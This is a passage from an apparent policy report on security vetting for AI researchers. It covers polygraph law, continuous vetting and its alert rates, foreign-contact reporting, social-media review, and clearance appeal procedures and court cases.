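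In 2001, Congress told the Energy Department to design a new polygraph programme that took the forthcoming review into account. In April 2003, the department first proposed keeping the existing programme, citing the war in Iraq as one reason. Laboratory managers worried about morale and recruitment, and senior senators from both parties objected. By September, the deputy energy secretary was recommending mandatory testing for about 4,500 people instead of potentially more than 20,000.

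The department went further in the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). It rejected calls for abolition on the ground that Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph programme, but it stopped testing everyone in certain jobs. Under the new rule, it would test someone only if:

- a security evaluation raised concerns about foreign ties
- the person was to work on another agency's activities and that agency required a test
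- another agency requested a test before the person was assigned to it
- the department selected the person at random
- the department was investigating a specific incident

The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007, roughly a tenth of the earlier potential total. It kept a ban on dismissing people or refusing them access solely because of a test result. The department said the change ended general screening without specific cause, which is slightly misleading because it kept random tests, which require no suspicion. It kept them for their deterrent value, citing the committee's view that unpredictable tests probably deter people better than scheduled ones. The Code of Federal Regulations still provided for the department's polygraph tests in August 2026.

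The Energy Department's scientists had unusually strong reasons to put up with polygraph tests, because they had chosen classified work and few other employers needed people who could design nuclear weapons. An AI researcher who resents a polygraph can often move to a competitor or another country, so an AI company with a similar programme would probably lose more of its staff.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

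Most private companies could not start such a programme on their own. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, a private employer generally may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. It may not ask about the results of a test taken elsewhere, or punish someone for refusing one. The Code of Federal Regulations applies these rules to staff of any citizenship, including researchers on work visas, and to foreign companies operating in the United States. The maximum civil penalty is $26,262 per violation, according to J. J. Keller's *Civil money penalties* (2026). A leading AI company could easily afford that for one illegal test, but illegally testing everyone in the narrow case could bring penalties of about $131 million.

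The ban covers voice-stress analysers and "any other similar device" used to judge someone's honesty. A company that used AI to look for signs of lying in an applicant's voice would therefore probably break the law. Written honesty tests remain legal.

An employer can request a polygraph when investigating a specific loss, including the theft of trade secrets. The employee must have had access to whatever was stolen, and the employer must reasonably suspect that person and explain why in writing at least 48 hours before the test. A company whose model weights were stolen could ask an engineer who had copied them at 3 a.m. to take a test. It could not test everyone with access, because access alone is not usually enough for reasonable suspicion. This exception fits the evidence fairly well, since polygraphs work better on known events and on people who are already suspected. State law may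 still forbid the test.

Another exception allows firms that mainly supply security staff to give polygraph tests to applicants who will guard proprietary information. Such a firm could therefore test an applicant for a job guarding a data centre, even though an employer could not test an applicant for an engineering job with access to the model weights stored there.

Federal exemptions could reach much further into AI companies. The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection* (2024) does not stop the federal government from testing "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department for counterintelligence purposes. The clause does not require the employee to have a clearance, see classified information or work on the contract. If an AI company sold the department a chatbot, the exemption could on its face cover a researcher on an unrelated team. However, other Defense Department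 rules may limit whom its examiners can test, and the exemption lifts the Act's ban without obliging anyone to take a test.

Separate exemptions cover employees of contractors to the CIA and the NSA, and anyone assigned to a space where people produce, process or store sensitive cryptologic information for those agencies. These exemptions could cover AI companies' employees if the NSA brought the companies' code-breaking research under contract, as it might under the restrictions it is considering. Other exemptions cover some consultants with access to Top Secret information and people working on FBI contracts.

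All these exemptions apply only to tests by the federal government, so a company with a defence contract could not hire its own examiner. Federal agencies also could not test a company's staff merely because the company had accepted their help with vetting under the June 2026 memorandum. They would need one of the specific exemptions, because the Code of Federal Regulations does not extend the government's general exclusion from the Act to the employees of its private partners.

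The Act also excludes state and local governments as employers. If Hannah works for a private university, it generally cannot ask her to take a polygraph, but at a state university the Act probably would not protect her from her employer, and she would have to rely on state law or her contract.

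## Continuous vetting and social-media review

Background investigations and polygraphs assess a person at one point in time, but someone who passes at 30 may be in debt, angry or under foreign pressure at 40. Agencies therefore keep checking the people they approve. Most of this continuous vetting is done through automated searches of records. Cleared people must also report certain details of their lives, and agencies may look at what they post in public.

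### How an alert works

Walsh and colleagues list seven kinds of information that the automated checks cover: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and eligibility or other agency-specific information. People in riskier jobs get more checks.

Some checks run on a schedule and others follow a particular event, according to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net. For other checks, the record holder sends DCSA any new information. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies DCSA if they match prints from a later arrest.

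Suppose police arrest a cleared engineer for drunk driving. A misdemeanour arrest meets DCSA's threshold, so the system generates an alert. An analyst checks that the record belongs to the engineer, that it meets the threshold, and that nobody has already evaluated it. Investigators then find out what happened, and adjudicators decide what to do. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency may in some cases suspend or revoke the clearance, or it may work with the person to deal with the problem, which here might mean alcohol treatment.

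An alert does not suspend anyone automatically. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, explains that suspension is a separate, interim step. It cuts off the engineer's access before a final decision. Whether a contractor's suspended employee still gets paid depends on the employment agreement, company policy and the government contract, according to the same site's *Clearance Suspended Under Continuous Vetting*.

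### Mistaken matches and faulty records

Analysts have to confirm identities because database searches often match the wrong person. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other threats. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The resulting class action, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, covered 8,185 people the bureau had flagged the same way.

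DCSA should make fewer mistakes of this kind because it has each person's date of birth, Social Security number and usually fingerprints, but not every outside database has all of these. Matching by name would be especially unreliable for Chinese researchers, since many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Roman alphabet.

A record can also be misleading even when it is matched to the right person. A court may dismiss a charge without the dismissal reaching the database that recorded the arrest, or an identity thief may run up debts in a researcher's name. In such cases, matching the name and Social Security number doesn't show that the researcher did anything wrong, so someone still has to ask her about the record.

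The vetting system makes errors of its own. DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026) describes a software release on 22 January that made some Defense Department personnel appear to have left continuous vetting when they had not. DCSA announced a correction eight days later.

### How many alerts there are

In September 2026, DCSA told contractors that about 948,000 of their employees were in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled (Jamison, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, 2026). ClearanceJobs gives 984,000 for the same meeting, so one source probably swapped two digits. Either figure implies a total enrollment of nearly four million. The main gap in enrollment is among people in public trust jobs that involve no classified information. According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies had enrolled 54% of them by mid-2026, up from 27% three quarters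 earlier.

The number of alerts has varied widely. In February 2026 testimony on DCSA's computer systems, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. For later quarters, the government has published a chart without numbers. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones measured the chart's bars and found a peak of about 125,000 in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2025, followed by an unexplained drop to about 50,000.

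It is hard to find out what share of alerts prove valid. A slide that DCSA (2021) showed to contractors lists 44,000 valid alerts about 16,000 people and describes 19,000 of them as "actionable", with a note that 43% were "not previously known". Since 19,000 is 43% of 44,000, the actionable alerts are probably the ones that gave DCSA new information. ClearanceJobsBlog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* instead treats only 8,000 of the 19,000 as new, which may be a misreading. Either way, the slide counts only valid alerts, so it leaves out the matches that analysts had already rejected.

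The Department of Homeland Security seems to count alerts more broadly. It handled more than 500,000 in a single quarter of 2026, about ten times Jones's estimate for the council's government-wide chart a few months earlier. According to Jamison, 92% (about 460,000) were low-risk, 6% medium-risk and 2% (about 10,000) high-risk, and the average review took 13 days.

All these numbers may be unreliable. GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous-vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete.

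The most useful official figure for planning comes from the Performance Accountability Council, which reported that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, the 5,000 people in the narrow case would generate about 226 alerts a year, and the 70,000 in the broad case about 3,200. The actual numbers might be lower, because most of the contractor alerts in 2021 concerned crime and money, and well-paid researchers probably default on fewer debts. Frequent foreign travel could raise them.

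Serious alerts need an investigator. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows DCSA's inventory of these cases rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. An open case can stop someone from moving to a new contract or programme, and ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timetable for when DCSA will resolve one. AI companies often move people between projects, so a disputed debt could keep an engineer off a new team for months without anyone deciding that she was a risk.

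DCSA sometimes cannot reach the person concerned. Contractors have asked it to involve their security officers earlier, since these officers know who still works at the company and how to contact them. That would speed up the process, but an employer might then learn about an arrest or a bankruptcy before the government had checked whether the record was accurate.

### People who change after approval

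The best argument for continuous vetting is that many insiders become security risks after they are hired. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was in debt. He later bought a house for $540,000 in cash. An investigator in 1962 could not have found those debts, but routine financial checks might have drawn attention to him in the 1980s.

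Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, is a closer case. Google hired Ding in 2019, and according to the indictment he began copying files in May 2022. The next month a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. From October he spent about five months in China raising money for the company. Criminal and credit checks would probably have found nothing, but travel records would have shown a long absence. A Top Secret holder would also have had to report both the trip and the foreign business. Ding could have lied, but a lie about the trip would have been easy to check.

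Some insiders do not follow this pattern. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, had agreed to help the Cubans before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She acted out of political conviction and took almost no money, so record checks would have found little.

Officials have some evidence that the checks find information people had not reported. In an Army pilot that the White House budget office described in 2014, checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilians and contractors found new adverse information about 731 of them (22%). The Army suspended or revoked the clearances of 99 people (3%) because the information was serious enough. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, cites a later alert about a fugitive arrest warrant. Few people would object to an agency learning quickly that someone with a clearance is wanted by the police.

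The Performance Accountability Council estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier for high-risk jobs and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. DCSA's 2021 slide gives similar figures, which the agency calculated by counting the time left until the person's next reinvestigation. The estimates mainly reflect how rarely the government used to check on people. Neither the estimates nor the Army pilot shows how many of the problems found would have led to a leak.

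For AI companies, a more basic limitation is that the databases cover a person's life outside work. An engineer with no debts who copies model weights onto a drive leaves no trace in court or credit records. The employer's computer logs are far more likely to show the copying.

### What cleared people must report

SEAD 3, a directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017), also requires cleared people to report on themselves. Top Secret holders must report more types of information than Secret holders.

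| Matter | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Approval in advance | Approval in advance |
| Close or continuing foreign contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign citizenship or passport | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests, and treatment for drugs or alcohol | Yes | Yes |
| Debts more than 120 days late | Yes | Yes |
| Marriage and cohabitants | No general duty | Yes |
| Foreign flatmates, after 30 days | No general duty | Yes |
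| Foreign business, bank accounts and property | No | Yes |
| Unusual gains of $10,000 or more | No | Yes |
| Approaches from the media seeking protected information | Yes | Yes |

A "cohabitant" is someone who shares a home and a bond of affection or obligation with the cleared person, so an ordinary flatmate does not count. Holders of a Secret clearance would still have to report a foreign partner, because the duty to report close foreign contacts applies at every level.

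The duty to report unusual gains would suit AI researchers poorly, because people at successful start-ups may receive or sell shares worth far more than $10,000, and it is unclear when such a gain becomes "unusual". The rule on the media is narrower. It covers both newspapers and national-security bloggers, but only when they seek classified or legally protected information, so it would not cover an ordinary conversation with a blogger about chip exports.

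Cleared people must also alert the agency if another cleared person drinks too much, has unexplained wealth, refuses to follow security rules, or seems to have a mental-health problem that could affect their ability to protect secrets. This requirement could catch an insider threat, since colleagues often notice trouble before it shows up in any database. It could also make people reluctant to tell a colleague that they are depressed.

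#### An academic's reporting burden

SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, wherever they live. Hannah Pruitt's husband is therefore a foreign national despite his green card, and so is a visiting student at the next desk.

People must report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with one in which they exchange personal information. They need not report limited or casual public contact. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* points out that exchanging personal information can make a contact reportable even without a close relationship. Co-authors who discuss only their experiments would probably fall outside the rule, but most people who work together for a year also talk about their children or their health.

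Suppose Hannah obtained a Top Secret clearance. She attends three conferences abroad each year, visits her in-laws in Chengdu once, and has ten foreign co-authors whom she knows fairly well. A rough estimate of her paperwork, at half an hour a report, would be:

| Report | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Itineraries for approval | 4 | 4 |
| Reports after travel | 4 | 4 |
| Foreign co-authors | 10 | 3 new ones |
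| Total | 18 reports, 9 hours | 11 reports, 5.5 hours |

This estimate leaves out her husband and his parents, whom she would also have to report. Each itinerary includes her dates, carriers, passport details, foreign companions and planned meetings with foreigners. After the trip she must add any unplanned contacts, and she could easily have dozens at a large conference. If her agency wanted an entry for everyone she spoke to, the estimate would be much too low.

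The need for permission is a bigger problem than the nine hours, which is less than many academics spend on a single grant application. An agency can refuse a trip it considers an unacceptable risk, and SEAD 3 sets no deadline for the agency's answer. If Hannah had a paper accepted at a conference in Beijing, she might have to withdraw it, or book flights without knowing whether she could go. She would face the same uncertainty about visiting her husband's parents.

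Hannah's reporting burden would depend largely on whether her university trips counted as official. Agencies set their own reporting rules for travel and contacts that are part of a person's official duties. A conference on unclassified research might not count as official if she held her clearance for a separate government project. A scheme designed for AI researchers could treat all conferences as official and require one annual list, which would remove most of the burden.

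If the 70,000 people in the broad case each took two foreign trips a year, they would need 140,000 approvals. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* already acknowledges the difficulty of having more than a million cleared contractor employees at 12,000 sites enter their trips one by one.

### Reading public posts

The government's rules on social media in clearance cases are fairly restrained. The Security Executive Agent's directive SEAD 5 (2016) lets agencies collect public posts that bear on the adjudicative guidelines. *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, makes clear that the directive does not require them to do so.

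Investigators need the person's signed release before they start. They may not ask for passwords or logins, or get around privacy settings by sending a friend request or having a third party send one. They should not deliberately collect posts about other people, and must usually discard any they collect by accident.

"Public" here includes anything that members of the public can subscribe to or buy, so an agency could apparently buy a commercial archive containing posts that the author had since deleted.

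If a post looks damaging, investigators must make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that it belongs to the person. An agency may not refuse or revoke a clearance solely because of an uncorroborated post, and someone who is refused gets the same review as in any other clearance case. These are good safeguards, but a company that searched its applicants' accounts would not have to follow them.

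Visa applicants have had far less protection than Americans applying for a Top Secret clearance, who could keep their social-media accounts private. In June 2025 the State Department told people applying for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public so that officials could read them. In December it extended the instruction to applicants for H-1B work visas, including engineers seeking ordinary jobs.

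#### What official trials found

Official trials of social-media screening have produced little. The Department of Homeland Security began testing it on immigration applicants in 2015, and its inspector general reviewed the pilots in 2017. In one pilot, an automated tool sometimes picked out accounts that did not belong to the applicants, so staff had to check the results by hand. Officials concluded that manual searching worked better. The inspector general also found that the department had not set criteria for judging the pilots' success, which made them a poor basis for a larger programme.

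Since 2019 the State Department has required most visa applicants to list the social-media account names they used in the previous five years. This should remove much of the difficulty of matching accounts to people, at least for applicants who answer honestly. But intelligence officials thought the names added little or nothing to terrorism screening, as shown by government documents that the Knight First Amendment Institute's lawsuit made public in 2023.

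These trials looked mostly for links to terrorism. Screening AI researchers' social-media posts might do better at finding people who boast about unreleased models or advertise a second job in another country, but it would do worse at finding a careful spy, who has no reason to post anything revealing.

#### Hannah's pseudonymous account

Hannah posts about AI under a pseudonym. Anyone can read her posts, so SEAD 5 allows an investigator to collect them, but only Hannah and a few friends know that she wrote them. The directive does not directly address this situation. It forbids agencies from making people take "any action" that would disclose non-public social-media information, and Hannah's link to the account seems to be such information. An agency might reply that it wanted only a name and that the posts were already public.

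If a former colleague told the investigator that the account was Hannah's, the investigator would have to verify the tip before using anything damaging. Similar opinions or writing style would be weak evidence, because thousands of people post about the same papers in much the same way. The investigator could also ask her. Hannah might refuse to answer, arguing that SEAD 5 protects her, but refusing could raise doubts about her openness. Lying would be much worse and could be a crime.

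If Hannah admitted that the account was hers, its content would matter only where it fell under one of the guidelines. A joke about using cannabis last weekend would matter, as would a confidential result from a company she had worked with, but criticism of the government's AI policy should not. The pseudonym might interest an adjudicator if she were terrified of her university finding out, since someone could threaten to expose her. She could largely remove that concern by telling her supervisor, but she would lose the anonymity that let her write freely.

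### Automated checks on professors

The Pentagon is already planning to use AI to check researchers who hold no clearance, Sternstein reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). The department funds unclassified university research and has to assess whether the professors involved have worrying ties to China or other adversaries. The plan responds to a May 2025 report in which the department's inspector general found that a staff of two was too small to oversee the vetting of 27,000 awards.

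Two people reviewing every award themselves over one working year would have had about nine minutes for each, too little to do the job properly. Some automation therefore makes sense, especially for routine work such as comparing a professor's declared jobs with the affiliations on their papers.

Under the department's rules, a professor cannot lose funding merely for writing a paper with someone in China. Officials must look at the professor's outside money and affiliations, including when they existed and what they involved. The software might list a visiting lectureship that ended ten years ago as a current job, count two people on a 40-author paper as close collaborators, or combine the records of two researchers who share a name. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of the awards, the two overseers would have 540 false leads to investigate.

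The experts Sternstein quotes worry about missed spies as well as wrongly accused professors, because analysts busy with harmless partnerships may overlook a dangerous one. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, considers automated tools "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large datasets, but thinks human analysts should judge context and intent. His advice is sensible, but two analysts with a long list of flags would be tempted to accept the flags as correct.

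Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018. Prosecutors charged scientists, many of them of Chinese descent, over undisclosed links to China, and later dropped many of the cases. Sternstein's example of a "scientist-spy" shows how easily people can confuse undisclosed foreign ties with spying. It links to the case of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. A jury convicted him of lying to the government about his Chinese funding and of tax offences, but prosecutors never charged him with spying.

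The consequences are milder than in a clearance case, since a flagged professor who loses a grant can still do the research with other money. But the Pentagon's programme is a close model for vetting in the broad case, because it covers unclassified work, includes AI experts and relies on software to make up for a lack of staff.

### Evidence on chilled speech

People who think the government is watching may stop saying or reading lawful things. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count what people did not say or read.

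Some of the best evidence that surveillance discourages people from reading about sensitive subjects comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared visits to articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. Visits fell abruptly and stayed lower. Penney's 2016 study measured behavior rather than survey answers, and nobody had threatened the readers. A researcher whose job depended on vetting would have more reason to be careful, but also a clearer idea of what the government was looking for.

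In an experiment published in 2016, communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff asked 255 people about a Facebook post on US airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. Those reminded were less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, though mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The experiment was small and used a hypothetical post. Still, the result is slightly worrying for AI safety, where a company may badly need to hear from the one engineer who disagrees with everyone else.

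Lawsuits over the screening of foreigners provide more direct testimony. Two documentary-film organisations sued in 2019 over the rule that visa applicants must list their social-media accounts, arguing that it discouraged foreign film-makers from speaking online or visiting the United States. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023. In October 2025 the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students and postdocs, joined two other unions in a suit over the monitoring of non-citizens' posts. According to the unions' lawyers, most UAW members who answered a survey and knew about the monitoring had changed what they did online. The unions had an interest in that result, and members who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply.

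A federal judge in Boston ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Professors had testified that they stopped writing or attending protests out of fear. Their testimony is most relevant to AI researchers on visas, who could lose their home as well as their job, and much less relevant to citizens, who would normally lose a job at worst.

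None of these studies or cases measured the effect of continuous vetting on people who had agreed to it. Cleared employees may well speak less freely, but cautious people may also be more willing to take such jobs. The effect would probably be greater among academics, who did not choose a career in secret work and whose jobs depend on talking to strangers.

A treaty that banned some AI research would deliberately chill speech. Scher suggests that inspectors could monitor published AI research, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency collects scientific papers to look for undeclared nuclear work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Some researchers would also avoid related work that was still permitted, especially if the boundary was unclear. For example, a student interested in making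 models cheaper to run might choose another topic to avoid having to explain her work to an inspector.

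## Notice, hearings and appeals

People's options after failing vetting depend mainly on who employs them and which agency made the decision. Employees of defence contractors can argue their case before a judge, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that vetting was the reason.

### A contractor's case

Disputed contractor cases go to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), where Pentagon lawyers act as administrative judges. In *DOHA Hearings*, Jones describes a software engineer who received a statement of reasons in May 2025 and lost her case 266 days later. The government was shut down for 43 of those days, with every DOHA judge on furlough.

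Suppose a defence contractor hires Hannah Pruitt for a classified project. DCSA sends her a statement of reasons alleging that her husband and his parents are Chinese citizens and that she used cannabis until last year. The Code of Federal Regulations entitles her to specific reasons, an opportunity to respond and notice of her right to a hearing.

Hannah has 20 days from receiving the statement to admit or deny each allegation under oath, and if she wants a hearing, she must request it in the same document. If she misses the deadline without good cause, DOHA can stop processing her case and revoke any clearance she holds. An old ClearanceJobs article estimated that about 10% of people who receive a statement never reply. If her answer shows that the allegations are unfounded, the government's lawyer can withdraw the statement. If neither side asks for a hearing, a judge decides the case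 from the written record, after giving her 30 days to respond to the government's file.

At the hearing, the government must prove the facts it relies on by "substantial evidence". A DOHA judge quoted by Jones defines this as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance", so the government can succeed without showing that an allegation is more likely true than not. The applicant must then explain or mitigate the facts, and has the ultimate burden of persuasion.

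Hannah would probably admit both allegations, so the government would have nothing left to prove. The hearing would be about whether she had stopped using cannabis for good and whether Chinese officials could put pressure on her through her in-laws. A hearing is therefore less useful to her than to someone an investigator has confused with another person.

Hearings usually take place by video. Hannah could bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. The judge cannot issue subpoenas, so a former flatmate who knows she gave up cannabis could decline to testify.

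If the researcher loses, her notice of appeal must arrive within 15 days of the date on the decision, and her brief within 45 days of that date. A three-member Appeal Board looks for harmful errors and accepts no new evidence. Jones cites a 2019 decision in which the board held that disagreeing with how the judge weighed the evidence is not enough to win an appeal. DOHA does not publish how often the board reverses the judges' decisions.

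President Eisenhower's 1960 order on contractors' clearances generally lets applicants cross-examine people who have made damaging statements about them, with exceptions for some confidential informants and classified evidence. If a case depends partly on evidence that the applicant could not confront, only the Secretary of Defense can make the final decision to refuse a clearance, after personally reviewing the record. The secretary can also bypass the whole procedure, and that decision is conclusive.

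As a new applicant, Hannah would have to wait without access while the case continued, and her employer would not have to keep the job open. If she won, she could recover lost earnings only by proving that gross negligence by the department was the main cause of the loss, and she could not recover her legal fees. If she lost, she would have to wait a year from the judge's decision to reapply and find an employer willing to sponsor her again.

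### Federal employees, intelligence agencies and the Energy Department

Defense Department employees have long had weaker appeal rights than the department's contractors, as the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on DoD Security Clearance Adjudication and Appeal Process* (2003) pointed out. According to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Makes Significant Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures* (2025), until December 2024 civil servants and service members could reply to a statement of reasons only in writing. If DCSA then revoked their clearance, they could appear before a DOHA judge, but the judge only made a recommendation to an appeals board.

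The rules have changed twice since then. From 8 December 2024, DCSA held the personal appearances itself, before making its decision. People could therefore speak before they lost their clearance, but they had to speak to the agency proposing to revoke it. In January 2021, the department had instead ordered all its clearance hearings, including those of the NSA and other defence intelligence agencies, to move to DOHA by September 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* (2025) shows that by March 2025 DCSA was also offering its video appearances to contractors who needed access to SCI.

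A Department of Defense memorandum of 6 February 2026 lists the instructions behind this programme as cancelled. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must now refer all personal appearances to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which is more independent. According to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, its judges only recommend an outcome in these cases, so a civil servant can convince the judge and still lose before the appeals board.

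Intelligence agencies have more freedom. President Clinton's 1995 order requires them to explain their decision in writing as fully as national security permits, to allow a written reply and a personal appearance, and to let the person appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency must also provide the documents it relied on, but only those it would have to release under freedom-of-information or privacy law. The agency can skip any of these steps if its head or principal deputy personally certifies that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security, and nobody can challenge that certification.

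An AI company's engineer on an NSA project could face both systems. DOHA decides whether a contractor can have a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret clearance, while the NSA decides who can access its SCI. The engineer could win at DOHA and still be unable to do the job because the NSA denied SCI access.

The Energy Department holds its own hearings under 10 CFR 710. An employee or contractor who receives a notification letter has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal the judge's decision to a panel. Unlike DOHA judges, these judges can subpoena witnesses and documents. The department's procedures descend from those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

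| Person | Who hears the case | Who usually decides | What the agency can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor's employee | DOHA judge | The same judge, then the Appeal Board | Some informants' names and classified evidence |
| Defence civil servant or service member | DOHA judge | Appeals board of the person's service or agency | Material exempt from release under information or privacy law |
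| Intelligence agency employee | Agency official or panel | Panel or agency head | The same, plus any step that the agency head certifies as too dangerous |
| Energy Department employee or contractor | Energy Department judge | The same judge, then an appeal panel | Some informants' names and classified evidence |

None of these systems guarantees that a person will keep their pay or access during an appeal. A federal agency can suspend an employee without pay while it decides on the clearance, and a contractor may have no unclassified work to give a suspended employee.

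### The main court cases

The contractor hearings exist because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that worked for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secrets over alleged links to communists, although a review board had cleared him the year before. The company dismissed Greene, who could no longer work in his field. His salary fell from $18,000 as a manager to $4,400 as a draftsman. When he contested the decision, the government relied on statements from informants he could not identify or question.

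The Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's profession in this way. It did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed the procedure with clear authorisation, but it did say that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects the freedom to follow a chosen profession without unreasonable government interference. Eisenhower issued the order on contractors' clearances the following year.

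In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Rachel Brawner had no right to a hearing when the Navy took away her pass to the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. Brawner was a short-order cook at a privately run cafeteria there. The Navy said she had failed to meet security requirements and refused to explain further. The Court reasoned that the government was managing its own property and that Brawner could still work as a cook anywhere else, including at another of her employer's restaurants. It assumed that the Navy could not have excluded her on openly discriminatory grounds, such as her religion.

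The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions and his past drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

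The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the merits of the clearance decision. It could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one with the proper procedures, and whether Egan could have transferred to another post. The Court reasoned mainly that the president's authority as commander-in-chief includes control of national security information, that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge a prediction about someone's future behaviour. It also allowed for exceptions where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise".

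As Jones points out, *Egan* concerned one board's power to review one kind of decision. Lower courts have since applied its reasoning much more broadly, including to ordinary lawsuits. In April 2026, for example, a former Homeland Security employee lost a case alleging that the department had stalled his clearance in retaliation for his complaints of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held that *Egan* limits what courts may review but does not take away their jurisdiction, though this distinction did not change the result.

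A few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had dismissed a covert technician after he told a security officer that he was gay. The Court held that the law governing the CIA left dismissals to the director's discretion, so judges could not review whether this dismissal was necessary or advisable. They could still consider claims that it violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such review.

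The right to a hearing and to judicial review can offer little protection in practice. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist and US citizen, had worked at a naval reactor laboratory near Pittsburgh since 1990. He was also a prison imam and had publicly criticised the FBI's treatment of Muslims. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008 without its usual hearing, saying that holding one would endanger national security. In *El-Ganayni v. Department of Energy* (2010), the Third Circuit agreed that it could hear his claims of religious discrimination and retaliation for his speech. It dismissed them because a court would have to examine the merits of the decision to determine whether the department would have revoked his clearance anyway.

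The D.C. Circuit went further in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), brought by an FBI agent who had lost his clearance after failing polygraph tests. It held that *Egan* prevented it from considering his discrimination claims, and that his First Amendment claim raised a political question that courts could not answer. It considered his due-process claim but rejected it because he had no constitutionally protected interest in keeping a clearance. A researcher who lost her clearance because nervousness made her fail a polygraph would face the same obstacles in court.

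Courts are more willing to make an agency provide a procedure than to overturn its judgement. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let a group of officers appeal their dismissals. The agencies had fired them because of their diversity-related assignments. In August the government asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

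### Revocations aimed at lawyers and critics

Since 2025 the Trump administration has tested how far this deference goes by revoking clearances without the usual individual assessment. In February that year, the president ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of Covington & Burling lawyers who had helped the special counsel Jack Smith, according to an opinion in the WilmerHale case (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He issued orders against Perkins Coie in March and later against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. These four orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts.

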